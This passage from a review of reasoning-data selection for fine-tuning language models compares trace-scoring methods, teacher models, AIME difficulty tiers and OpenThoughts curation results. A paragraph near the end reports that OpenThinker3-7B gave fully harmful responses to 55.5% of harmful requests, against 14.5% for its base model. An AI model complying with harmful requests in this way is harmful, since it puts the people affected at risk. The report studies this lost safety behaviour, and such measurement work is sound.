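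*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* tests this on LIMO's 800 July problems. Four reasoning models each generated five correct traces per problem, and the selection methods chose five of the 20 traces for each problem, 4,000 in total. High-scoring traces had long steps, where a step is roughly a sentence.

Longer steps tend to have a higher average log probability because the first token of a step is hard to predict, and it counts for less when averaged over more tokens. The first token sets the direction of the reasoning, while the tokens that carry out the step are mostly easy to predict. In one example, the student gave the word "But" at the start of a step a log probability of −6.69, or about one chance in 800. If every first token scores −6 and every other token −0.3, a ten-token step averages −0.87 and a 60-token step about −0.40, although the reasoning in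 both is equally predictable.

In practice, the score also picks out a particular teacher. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 writes longer steps than the other three, and methods based on probability drew too heavily on a single source. The paper's remedy estimates by linear regression how much the share of first tokens lowers a trace's score, then removes that effect. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Base after fine-tuning on 4,000 traces chosen in different ways:

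| How the 4,000 traces were chosen | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, whole trace | 15.8 | 59.4 |
| Highest probability, step by step | 20.8 | 71.6 |
| At random | 24.2 | 73.2 |
| Shortest | 20.8 | 71.2 |
| Longest | 26.7 | 77.8 |
| Lowest corrected score | 28.3 | 77.4 |
| Highest corrected score | 30.8 | 80.0 |

Choosing the most probable traces gave a MATH500 score almost 14 points lower than choosing at random. These traces were also shorter than the ones left out (about 9,800 tokens on average, against 15,400), but length cannot be the main problem, because choosing the shortest traces gave a score 12 points higher.

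The evidence for the corrected score is weaker. If the score measured how useful a trace is, training on random traces should give results between those from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring traces. Instead, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring traces each beat the random ones on both tests. Either the random run was unlucky, or something other than the score's ranking, such as a better balance of teachers, explains the gain.

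The "step by step" row scores each step using only the question and the few steps before it. *The Signal is in the Steps* proposes a score of this kind, and likewise finds that whole-trace scoring works with a single teacher but fails when traces come from several. It argues that this is because students recombine familiar steps and do not memorise complete solutions. Here, step-by-step scoring did better than whole-trace scoring but no better than chance.

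The flawed solutions of Chandra and colleagues are a stronger reason not to judge training data by its probability under the student model. Their initial training loss was 0.59, compared with 0.86 for the human solutions, so the student assigned them much higher probability. Yet training on them produced less than half the accuracy that training on the human solutions did.

### The same problems, two teachers

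*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* reports the same conflict between probability and usefulness at much larger scale. It fine-tuned four base models on correct traces from an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 and, separately, on correct traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, using the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the R1 traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, so the students fitted the R1 traces far better, yet they scored higher after training on gpt-oss. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-32B reached 76.3% with gpt-oss and 71.5% with R1, while Llama3.1-8B reached 50.5% with gpt-oss and 29.5% with R1. Neither more training steps nor a higher limit on response length closed the gap.

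Much of R1's low loss came from routine tokens, such as the digits of a simple sum, which the students could predict almost perfectly. The two losses were much closer (1.5 and 1.8) on words that begin a new step in the reasoning.

A language model also labelled each step by its function. In R1's traces, 33.3% of the steps proposed a new approach and 62.0% continued the current one. For gpt-oss, the shares were 22.5% and 74.6%. After proposing an approach, R1 immediately proposed another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss, and students trained on R1's traces learned the same pattern.

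Deleting steps harms some traces more than others. Removing a random 10% of the steps from the gpt-oss traces lowered accuracy noticeably, but it did little harm to the R1 traces and in a few cases improved results. Missing steps do harm only to the extent that later steps depend on them. Some material is better left out, and *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) looks for it in the text that comes after a trace has reached its conclusion.

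To reduce wandering, the reasoning-patterns study ranked R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest such steps, 57.4% on the full set and 56.2% on the half with the most. LIMO's July scoring formula instead favors traces that use "perhaps" and "might" often.

The filter did not simply remove long traces. Dropping the longest fifth of traces lowered the average to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 49.5% to 44.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Long traces were valuable if they developed their ideas far enough to show whether those ideas worked.

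### What this implies about hard problems

If student models mainly learn a way of working, hard problems may help chiefly by drawing out varied reasoning, as Ye and colleagues expected when they built LIMO. Two results point in this direction. Du and colleagues found that hard and easy problems gave similar accuracy when trace length was roughly equal. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned base models only on problems that the models could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base, and both models still improved on other tests, although such problems can teach a model very little new mathematics. Hard problems are therefore not necessary for improvement, but they might have improved the models further.

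The most direct evidence against this account would be that hard problems work better than easy ones even when the same teacher writes both sets of traces and the traces match in length, branching and checking. None of the corruption experiments varied difficulty in this way, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose hard problems for all of theirs. A fairer test of wrong answers would compare correct and incorrect traces for the same problems. If the incorrect traces lowered scores by well over 3 points, that would also count against this account, because the difficulty of the failed problems must have been hiding the harm.

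Another test would keep a trace's sequence of attempts and checks but replace its central idea with a false one. Training on fully flawed solutions comes closest to this test, and it hurt performance badly, but nobody controlled the structure of those solutions. If ideas matter as well as form, hard problems could have a second advantage, because solving them often requires ideas that easy problems don't.

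## Which test problems a small fine-tune makes solvable

Most of the scores so far are averages over a whole test. An average can't show whether fine-tuning makes a model slightly better at every problem, or makes some problems easy and leaves others out of reach. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, looked at this problem by problem on AIME24. (Their study is separate from the 2026 one by Sun, Yu and colleagues on gaps in benchmark difficulty.)

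The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for five epochs on subsets of OpenR1-Math-220k, which pairs NuminaMath problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1. They first removed traces that reached a wrong answer. Each model attempted each AIME24 problem eight times. Where results were close, the researchers trained four models with different random seeds.

### Four tiers of AIME24 problems

Sun and colleagues ranked the 30 problems by the average accuracy of six existing models: the base model, LIMO, s1.1, R1, QwQ-32B and STILL-3, which can run Python code while it reasons. They divided the problems into four tiers. The last three columns give average accuracy in percent.

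| Tier | Problems | Criterion | Base model | LIMO | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | Base model above 50% | 71.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Medium | 10 | Small fine-tunes above 50% | 13.8 | 87.5 | 98.8 |
| Hard | 12 | All remaining problems | 1.0 | 28.1 | 78.1 |
| Extremely hard | 4 | Under 10% across the models | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

The base model never solved half of the medium problems, and its 1.0% on the hard tier is a single success in 96 attempts.

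The criteria make some of the findings true by definition. Small fine-tunes do well on the medium tier because it consists of problems that small fine-tunes solve, and models do badly on the extremely hard tier because it consists of problems that almost no model solved. The size of the jump on the medium tier, from 14% to about 90%, is a real finding, and so is the fact that new models, trained on different data, succeed and fail on the same groups of problems.

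### Scores in each tier as the training set grows

The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on sets of 100 to 20,000 traces, followed by the accuracy of two public models trained from the same base model on much larger sets.

| Training traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
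| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker-32B) | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2-32B) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |

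Sun and colleagues conclude that 500 to 1,000 traces are enough to reach about 90% accuracy on the medium tier. In their results, 500 traces fall a little short, at 82.5%, but 1,000 are enough. After that, the medium tier has almost no room to improve. The model trained on 1,000 traces solves about 12 more problems per attempt at the exam than the base model, and eight of those are medium. Increasing the number of traces from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about three more solved problems, nearly all of them hard.

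The subject of the training problems hardly affected scores on the medium tier. Models trained on 1,000 problems from a single field, such as calculus or logic puzzles, all scored between 87.5% and 92.9%. The teacher model mattered much more. The original s1, trained on Gemini traces, scored 58.8% on the medium tier, and s1.1, trained on R1 traces for the same questions, scored 91.3%. On the whole exam, s1 scored 35.8% and s1.1 scored 56.3%, but the s1 team's release card lists both at 56.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that published scores from a single run may be inflated. Budget forcing, which the card's figures include, could also explain part of the difference.

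On the hard tier, they say accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of traces and levels off at about 65%. The table doesn't fit either claim well. Logarithmic growth would add the same number of points at every doubling, but the gains shrink from 17 points between 500 and 1,000 traces to 10 at the next doubling and 4 between 5,000 and 10,000. The 65% comes from OpenThinker2 alone, and one model can't show that the curve has flattened. Their own runs level off near 50%, and OpenThinker and the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled with 800,000 examples (50.0%) score about the same. Each figure comes from at most 96 attempts unless there were several seeds, so differences of 5 points mean little.

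Two features of the design may have affected the shape of the curve. The number of updates grew with the data, from about 16 for 100 traces to over 3,000 for 20,000, so the smallest runs may have been too short. That would explain why training on 100 traces left the model worse than before. Sun and colleagues also label every set in the table "long", which elsewhere in the paper means the longest traces available. If they chose the longest traces at every size, the larger sets contained shorter traces on average, which would flatten the curve at the largest sizes.

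### Errors that multiply

Their explanation for the hard tier is that its problems need many steps, and a model has to get every one right. If step i succeeds with probability s<sub>i</sub> and the steps are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{solve the problem}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n$$

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves a 20-step problem about 67% of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup>). At 99% per step this rises to 82%, and at 95% it falls to 36%. Small improvements in per-step reliability therefore have large effects on long problems. If every hard problem had 20 equal steps, LIMO's 28.1% would correspond to 93.9% per step and R1's 78.1% to 98.8%. On this account, the small fine-tune can already do the mathematics, and more data makes it more reliable.

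To test the idea, Sun and colleagues split two hard problems into subquestions, each of which includes the results of the earlier ones. In one problem, a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10 is inscribed in a circle, and the tangents at two corners meet at a point D. The task is to find the length of the chord from the third corner, A, towards D. The table gives the percentage of eight attempts that succeeded.

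| Step | LIMO | s1.1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of A | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Centre and radius of the circle | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Coordinates of D | 87.5 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Length of the chord | 25.0 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Product of the four | 19.1 | 32.8 | 87.5 |
| Whole problem, measured | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 |

The product comes within one attempt of the measured result for all three models, but most of the losses come from the last step, where LIMO succeeded only a quarter of the time. On the other problem, about a tetrahedron, all three models always got two of the three subquestions right and differed only in calculating the volume, where LIMO scored 0%, s1.1 25% and QwQ-32B 100%. LIMO still solved the full problem once, so it wasn't completely incapable of that step. In both problems, a single heavy calculation describes the obstacle better than an accumulation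 of small slips, but two problems are few to generalise from.

Independence is also a simplification, since a reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake, or replace a correct result with a wrong one. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, found that about 38% of R1's wrong responses at the lowest difficulty had contained the right answer before the model abandoned it. It also found that in R1's failed attempts to find the rank of a matrix, the share of the text spent on calculation fell from about 65% to under 40% as the matrices grew, and guesses about the answer took its place. The calculations R1 did carry out were more accurate on the larger matrices. Some failures on long problems therefore come from skipping calculations, which the multiplication model doesn't cover.

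The instability account explains why repeated attempts help so much. LIMO averaged 53.8% on AIME24, but in eight attempts it solved about 26 of the 30 problems at least once, compared with 27 for R1. LIMO apparently solved every problem outside the top tier. This is good evidence for the elicitation view of Ye and colleagues, at least for the problems it solved. Lucky guesses are rare in eight attempts but become a serious concern at the numbers some other studies use. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with no reasoning training solved 25 of the 30 problems at least once in 4,096 attempts. With that many attempts, random guessing among the thousand possible answers would have a 98% chance of success on any given problem.

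### Curated sets against random and larger ones

Sun and colleagues also tested whether 1,000 carefully chosen traces could substitute for a larger set. For each of the 12 hard problems, they used text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to find the 90 most similar questions in the pool, about 1,000 in all. The model trained on this set scored 33.6% on the hard tier, compared with 28.4% for a random set of the same size. Doubling the random set raised its score to 38.5%, a gain of 10 points (the paper's text gives 7). They conclude that scale helps more than curation, and note that the curated set had an unfair advantage because they used the test questions to select it.

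The conclusion is probably right, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The two gains differ by 5 points on 12 problems, which is within the noise. The method also selects for resemblance to the test, whereas LIMO and s1 selected for difficulty and the quality or length of the traces. If the "long" label applies here too, the random set had already been selected for length, as in s1.

LIMO and s1.1 scored 53.8% and 56.3% on the whole exam, while four models trained on random sets averaged 55.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Months of work on selecting examples produced no measurable gain on this test, which agrees with Huang and Guo's result for random OpenThoughts examples.

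The choice of the 1,000 problems still matters. Sun and colleagues built two more sets from the questions most and least similar to the medium and hard problems. The model trained on the similar set matched the one trained on the random set, at 56.0%, but the model trained on the dissimilar set scored 49.6%. Subject also mattered on the hard tier, where a model trained only on calculus scored 18.0% and one trained only on geometry scored 37.2%. The geometry set may have had an advantage because several of the hard problems are geometric, or its traces may have been longer or harder. Whole-exam scores do stay within about 4 points of 55%, as Sun and colleagues stress, but they hide this spread on the hard tier.

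Ye and colleagues claimed in LIMO that a few hundred good examples could beat a hundred times as many. In their February comparison, LIMO led a model they had trained on OpenThoughts-114k by 57.1% to 50.2%. Here OpenThinker-32B, which the OpenThoughts team trained on its own 114,000 examples, leads LIMO by 64.2% to 53.8%. This reversal strengthens the suspicion that the February baseline was poorly trained. LIMO's own size ablation, in which 2,000 examples beat 800, also supports this.

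The weaker claim still holds. The first 1,000 random traces raised the AIME24 score by 41 points, and the next 19,000 raised it by 8. A small set is enough for medium problems, and the extra data helps only on some harder ones.

The analysis uses only 30 problems, and its argument about scale depends on a single tier of 12. Sun and colleagues repeated it on AIME 2025, where the base model passed 50% on only one problem, so they merged the easy tier into the medium one. As before, fine-tuning on a thousand traces gave nearly perfect scores on the medium problems, more data improved results on the hard tier, and LIMO and s1.1 did about as well as random sets. The replication is useful, though it uses a later edition of the same contest. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test that also needs specialist knowledge, the small fine-tunes barely helped. In the exact-answer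 format, the base model scored 5.6%, s1.1 5.2%, LIMO 7.6% and OpenThinker 9.6%.

### The four hardest problems

No amount of data in these runs made the extremely hard tier solvable. The only nonzero score, 0.8% at 1,000 traces, is one success in 128 attempts. Sun and colleagues therefore studied by hand how R1 handles three of the four problems, choosing R1 because the fine-tuned models had learned from its traces. They argue that these problems go unsolved for a different reason, that R1 settles on a familiar method that doesn't suit them.

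One problem colours each corner of a regular octagon red or blue at random and asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The count is easier when split by the number of blue corners. All 93 colourings with at most three blue corners work, as do 22 of those with exactly four. None with five or more work, so the answer is 115/256. R1 instead counted by rotation, which requires a long correction for colourings that work under several rotations. General advice to choose an easier method didn't help, but telling R1 to do casework on the positions of the blue corners did. When asked only about the case of four blue corners, R1 found all 22 colourings, but it counted only 10 when solving the full problem.

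On another problem, R1 reached 384, one less than the right answer, but rejected it as implausibly large. The remaining problem asks for the number of rectangles inside a twelve-sided polygon. R1 failed with every hint, even one that spelled out the symmetry and the final multiplication by three. R1 had to work without the diagram, which probably made the problem harder for it than for a contestant.

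They also found that models trained on different subjects solved medium problems in much the same way as R1, and took this as a sign that supervised fine-tuning teaches a narrow set of strategies. They had a language model compare summaries of the solutions, and it rated about half the pairs "almost identical" and the rest "mostly similar". But the comparison had no baseline, and correct solutions to the same problem tend to resemble each other. The human solution that the paper prints as a contrast sets two sides of a box equal and solves the same cubic equation as the models.

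Later models solved some problems in the hardest tier. NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*, a model card from July 2025, describes a family of Qwen2.5 models trained only by supervised fine-tuning, on 5 million responses from a newer version of R1. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.2% on AIME24. A model that always failed the four hardest problems could score at most 86.7%, so this one must solve some of them some of the time. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, it answered 28 of the 30 problems correctly, including at least two of the four hardest. The 7-billion-parameter version did equally well under majority voting.

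More data can't be the only cause, because the teacher had also improved. According to The Decoder, the newer R1 scored 91.4% on AIME24 in DeepSeek's own tests, up from 79.8% for the original. The limit that Sun and colleagues found was therefore largely the limit of the original R1, though some of the gain could come from AIME24 problems that leaked into training data. Frontier models have since passed that limit. The top score on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, was 98.1% when the page was archived in April 2026, and a model that missed those four problems could have scored at most 93.3%.

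It is less settled whether reinforcement learning can do the same without a stronger teacher. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a larger scale in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*. They sorted 1,000 questions by how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved them in eight attempts, then trained the model for 120 steps with each method. Reinforcement learning did better on the easy and medium questions. Supervised fine-tuning on R1 traces did better on questions the model had failed in all eight attempts, but it also made the model fail some that it used to get right. The base model may sometimes be able to solve questions in the hardest group, since a question with a 10% pass rate has a 43% chance of eight failures in a row.

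Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion from repeated sampling. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when allowed a few attempts per problem, but fewer when allowed tens or hundreds. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's correct answers to the AIME24 problems it solved less than 5% of the time. Five of the six clear cases included at least one valid solution. On this evidence, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve occasionally, which would help with the hard tier more than the hardest one. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning improves the execution of a solution but not the planning.

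There are counterexamples, mostly in programming. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that, on each of two coding benchmarks, reinforcement learning let a strong fine-tuned model solve more than ten problems it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a 4-billion-parameter model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving every test problem in a family of invented programming puzzles. Rewarding only complete solutions from the start failed, because the model never produced one to learn from. The researchers instead began with partial credit for each test case passed, then rewarded only complete solutions, and accuracy rose abruptly about 450 steps after the switch. An AIME problem has a single integer answer, so it offers no such partial credit. In *OMEGA*, ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that a familiar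 method could solve left accuracy near zero on most related problems that needed a new method. Its examples of such problems include the one about how many times two graphs cross, on which R1 had rejected 384.

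## OpenThoughts: selection methods compared at large scale

Sun and colleagues concluded that adding data helps more on hard problems than curating it does, but they tried only one kind of curation. *OpenThoughts* compares dozens of curation methods, using more than 1,000 experiments to find which ways of choosing questions, traces and teachers produce the best student model.

In each experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples in one subject (mathematics, code or science) and ran it on eight tests. Three tests were in mathematics (AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500), three in programming and two in science (GPQA Diamond and JEEBench, which is drawn from the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes). DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces unless the experiment was about the teacher. The strategy with the highest average over all eight tests usually became the default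 for the next step, so a set of coding questions could be chosen because it raised the model's mathematics scores.

The published standard errors, about one point for the mathematics average, come from testing each trained model repeatedly. They leave out the variation between training runs, which seems to be larger. The study includes one recipe, 31,600 questions from the best mathematics source, three times, as a candidate source, as a mixture containing only that source, and as the random baseline for the question filters. It averaged 58.8, 60.1 and 56.6 on the mathematics tests. A difference of 3 or 4 points between two strategies is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

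### Question sources and mixtures

The first step compared more than 60 sources of questions. Among the mathematics sources, the average score on the mathematics tests ranged from 38.6 for the worst to 58.8 for the best. The base model averages 46.3, so fine-tuning it on 31,600 long R1 traces for questions from the worst source lowered its average by 7.7 points.

The two best mathematics sources, OpenMath-2-Math and NuminaMath, scored almost the same, although a language model wrote the questions in the first and people wrote those in the second. DeepMath, the collection of difficult problems on which Li and colleagues compared human and model difficulty, scored 55.6, so a reputation for hard problems was no advantage here. The best code sources were code-golf puzzles, which ask for the shortest possible program, and competitive programming problems. The best science sources were physics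 questions from the StackExchange forum and questions extracted from organic chemistry textbooks.

The researchers then mixed the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources in equal parts. The best mathematics source alone scored 60.1 on the mathematics tests, and a mixture of 16 scored 50.3. For code, two sources did best, scoring 41.3 over all eight tests against 36.4 for 16 sources. In science, one source and two sources did equally well, and larger mixtures did worse. Because each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, this experiment doesn't show whether variety is harmful in itself, but it does show that variety didn't make up for the drop in source quality.

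### Filtering by rated difficulty and by response length

The next step bears most directly on whether hard problems are what matters. The researchers took the best sources and kept 31,600 questions from each pool by one of several rules:

- Rated difficulty: GPT-4o-mini scores each question for difficulty, and the filter keeps the hardest.
- Response length: a small OpenAI model answers each question directly, and the filter keeps the questions that drew the longest answers.
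- AskLLM: a language model judges the questions in another way.
- Embeddings: the filter selects questions by their distance from one another or from reference texts in a numerical representation of meaning.
- fastText: a small text classifier learns to tell questions in a good source from those in a poor one.

Each cell below shows the average on tests in the same subject as the training questions, with the average over all eight tests in brackets.

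| Filter | Mathematics questions | Code questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.6 (35.2) | 28.6 (39.7) | 44.6 (33.8) |
| Rated difficulty | 59.3 (35.5) | 27.7 (43.0) | 46.4 (33.5) |
| Response length, GPT-4.1-mini | 66.0 (41.9) | 26.8 (40.5) | 50.9 (35.9) |
| Response length, GPT-4.1-nano | 64.5 (39.4) | 26.6 (42.2) | 50.2 (35.6) |
| Response length, GPT-4o-mini | 10.2 (6.8) | 25.6 (40.8) | 44.3 (34.9) |
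| AskLLM | 58.1 (36.3) | 28.8 (41.6) | 47.2 (35.3) |
| Embeddings | 57.0 (35.4) | 16.2 (36.9) | 48.4 (34.9) |
| Best fastText classifier | 54.9 (35.6) | 26.3 (40.5) | 48.7 (35.1) |

Selecting mathematics questions by response length, measured with GPT-4.1-mini, beat random selection by 9.4 points on the mathematics tests. The best of the three unfiltered runs was still 5.9 points behind. Selecting by rated difficulty gained 2.7 points, which is within the variation between runs, and embeddings gained almost nothing. Response length also gained the most on the science tests, at 6.3 points, followed by embeddings at 3.8 and rated difficulty at 1.8.

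The ratings may have performed poorly partly because they predict difficulty only loosely. In a separate check, R1 solved a little over 75% of the mathematics questions that GPT-4o-mini rated easiest and just under 57% of those it rated hardest. A ten-point scale also produces many ties among a million questions, while response length gives a finer ranking.

For coding questions, selection by rated difficulty won by the study's own rule, scoring 43.0 over all eight tests against 39.7 for random choice. The whole gain came from the mathematics and science tests, on which the model trained on hard questions scored almost 6 points higher. On the coding tests it did no better than random choice (27.7 against 28.6), and only AskLLM matched random choice there.

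Another experiment in the study gives some reason to doubt that such a gain lasts. When the researchers trained one model on each of two sets of coding questions, the models scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA Diamond. When they mixed each set with the same science data, both models scored 52.7. The final OpenThoughts dataset mixes all three subjects, so the advantage that led the researchers to choose the code filter may have disappeared in it.

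According to the study's text, the best filter improves results by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code. The tables show gains of 6.7 points in mathematics and 3.3 in code, so the text probably has its two figures swapped.

Selecting questions by response length works only if a suitable model writes the responses. With GPT-4o-mini, the mathematics filter produced a student that averaged 10.2 on the mathematics tests, compared with 46.3 for the base model before fine-tuning. OpenThoughts concludes that stronger models generally make better length filters. A drop this large suggests a more specific cause, perhaps that the longest GPT-4o-mini responses came from malformed questions that sent it into loops.

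The length filter may work because it selects hard questions, or because R1 then writes longer traces for them. The study has no run that fixes the number of training tokens, but a later step partly separates the two explanations. R1 answered each question 16 times, and the researchers trained one model on the eight longest answers to each question and another on the eight shortest. The two models scored 63.9 and 63.7 on the mathematics tests. Longer answers to the same questions made almost no difference, which suggests that the filter's gain comes from the questions. However, every question had already passed the length filter, so even the shortest answers may have been long enough.

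This filter uses the length of a different model's answer, whereas the longest-trace set in the s1 experiments was selected by the length of the teacher's own traces. The filter is therefore less likely to favour the teacher's failures.

Removing long traces altogether substantially lowered the student's score. Trained on 12,000 traces averaging 11,600 tokens, the student scored 34.0% on AIME24. Dropping every trace over 8,192 tokens lowered this to 22.0%, and dropping those over 2,048 lowered it to 16.7%. These cuts also shrank the dataset and probably removed the hardest questions, so they don't isolate the effect of length either.

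### Answers per question, answer filters and teachers

OpenThoughts next tested whether a fixed number of examples should cover many questions or give many answers to fewer questions. In mathematics, one answer to each of 31,600 questions gave 66.0 on the mathematics tests, and sixteen answers to each of about 2,000 questions gave 63.6. (The main text says that four answers per question did best, but one answer scored highest in the full results.) In code and science, sixteen answers did about as well as one. The team chose sixteen for all subjects because it makes a dataset easy to enlarge. The more interesting result for this report is that cutting the number of distinct mathematics problems by a factor of 16 lowered the score by only 2.4 points.

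Filtering the answers did not help. For mathematics, keeping only answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct gave 61.4, and keeping answers that agreed with the majority gave 62.3, compared with 64.8 for a random half. Li and colleagues had also found that traces with wrong final answers do little harm. But GPT-4o-mini had only the question and the answer, with no reference solution, and probably made many mistakes on olympiad-level material.

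The project's earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, had gone through a stricter check. For mathematics, a language model compared R1's answer with a reference solution, and for code, the researchers ran test cases. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on the checked set averaged 64.5 over the mathematics, code and science tests, compared with 62.1 for the one trained on the unchecked set. At 7 billion, the model trained on the unchecked set scored higher, with 45.0 against 41.9. The unchecked set has 173,000 examples and the checked set 114,000, so the two differ in size as well as correctness.

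The choice of teacher made a larger difference. With mathematics questions, traces from QwQ-32B gave a score of 71.6 on the mathematics tests, compared with 64.8 for traces from R1 and 49.0 for those from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. With code questions, QwQ led R1 by 2.3 points on the coding tests, and with science questions, R1 led QwQ by one point on the science tests.

QwQ is at least as strong as R1 in mathematics (78.3% against 76.0% on AIME24), so its success as a teacher there doesn't fit the description in *OpenThoughts* of a weaker model being the better teacher. That description is based on R1's higher average score, with leads of 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench. Phi-4 is better evidence that a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well it teaches, because it matches R1 on AIME24 but students learned much less from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also a weak teacher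 for the s1K questions. Its traces gave 40.0% on AIME24, against the 56.7% that the s1 release card lists, with budget forcing, for traces from Gemini or R1.

### The size of the gains

The table compares the main choices for mathematics by their effect on the average score on AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500. All rows except the last come from runs with 31,600 training examples.

| Choice | Comparison | Difference in points |
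|---|---|---|
| Source | Best source against the median source | +6.0 |
| Mixing | Best source against a mixture of 16 | +9.8 |
| Question filter | Longest GPT-4.1-mini responses against random choice | +9.4 |
| Question filter | Highest rated difficulty against random choice | +2.7 |
| Answers per question | Sixteen answers against one | −2.4 |
| Answer filter | Answers judged correct against a random half | −3.4 |
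| Teacher | QwQ-32B against R1 | +6.8 |
| Dataset size | 1.2 million mixed examples against 100,000 | +7.5 |

The length filter improves scores about as much as changing the teacher or using twelve times as much data. The comparison with data size understates the value of more data, because the larger model scores 93.5% on AMC23 and 90.0% on MATH500, which leaves little room to improve. On AIME24, the twelvefold increase raised the score from 54.3% to 69.0%.

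All of these measurements used a student with 7 billion parameters, and careful selection may matter less for a larger one. Huang and Guo compared LIMO with 1,000 OpenThoughts examples on Llama-3.1-8B and on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With ordinary training and testing, the Llama model scored 58.8% on MATH500 after training on LIMO and 44.2% after training on the OpenThoughts examples. On the Qwen model, the OpenThoughts examples did better. If filters mainly help weaker students, the gains in the table would shrink at 32 billion parameters, the size used in the LIMO and s1 experiments. The OpenThoughts study did not repeat its filter comparison at that size.

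### OpenThoughts3 and its 7B model

The team combined the best-performing strategies into OpenThoughts3, which has 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples. QwQ-32B generated the traces. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the version of the study submitted to a 2026 conference, gives the numbers at each stage. The mathematics part began with about 2.9 million questions, of which 53,000 remained after filtering, removal of duplicates and sampling. The full set of 1.2 million examples covers only about 75,000 distinct questions, with 16 answers each.

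Accuracy rose with dataset size from 316 examples up to about a million on most tests. It levelled off on AMC23 and MATH500 and did not respond to size on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers chose separate training settings for each range of sizes, with more epochs for the smaller sets, so the small sets did not get very short training runs. Accuracy also dipped at some sizes, including 100,000 examples on every coding test, and retraining did not fully explain the dips.

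The table gives the scores of the resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, next to those of its base model and the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with 800,000 examples. The researchers did not use AIME 2025 or the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT) in any of their earlier decisions.

| Test | Base model | R1-Distill-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 15.0 | 51.3 | 69.0 |
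| MATH500 | 70.8 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| HMMT | 2.0 | 25.0 | 42.7 |
| Average of 12 tests | 24.0 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

The gains on AIME 2025 and HMMT are good evidence that the recipe did not merely fit the eight development tests. Among the open models of similar size that the team tested, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B came closest, averaging 53.2 after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on 3.9 million examples. AceReason-7B, trained by reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems, was ahead on AIME24 with 71.0%.

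Training on long traces also weakened the model's refusals. The base model gave fully harmful responses to 14.5% of 400 harmful requests, and OpenThinker3-7B did so for 55.5%. The project's two earlier 7-billion-parameter models fell in between, at 36.8% and 42.8%. None of the OpenThoughts3 training data was about safety, and the researchers suggest adding some.

### LIMO's weak baseline

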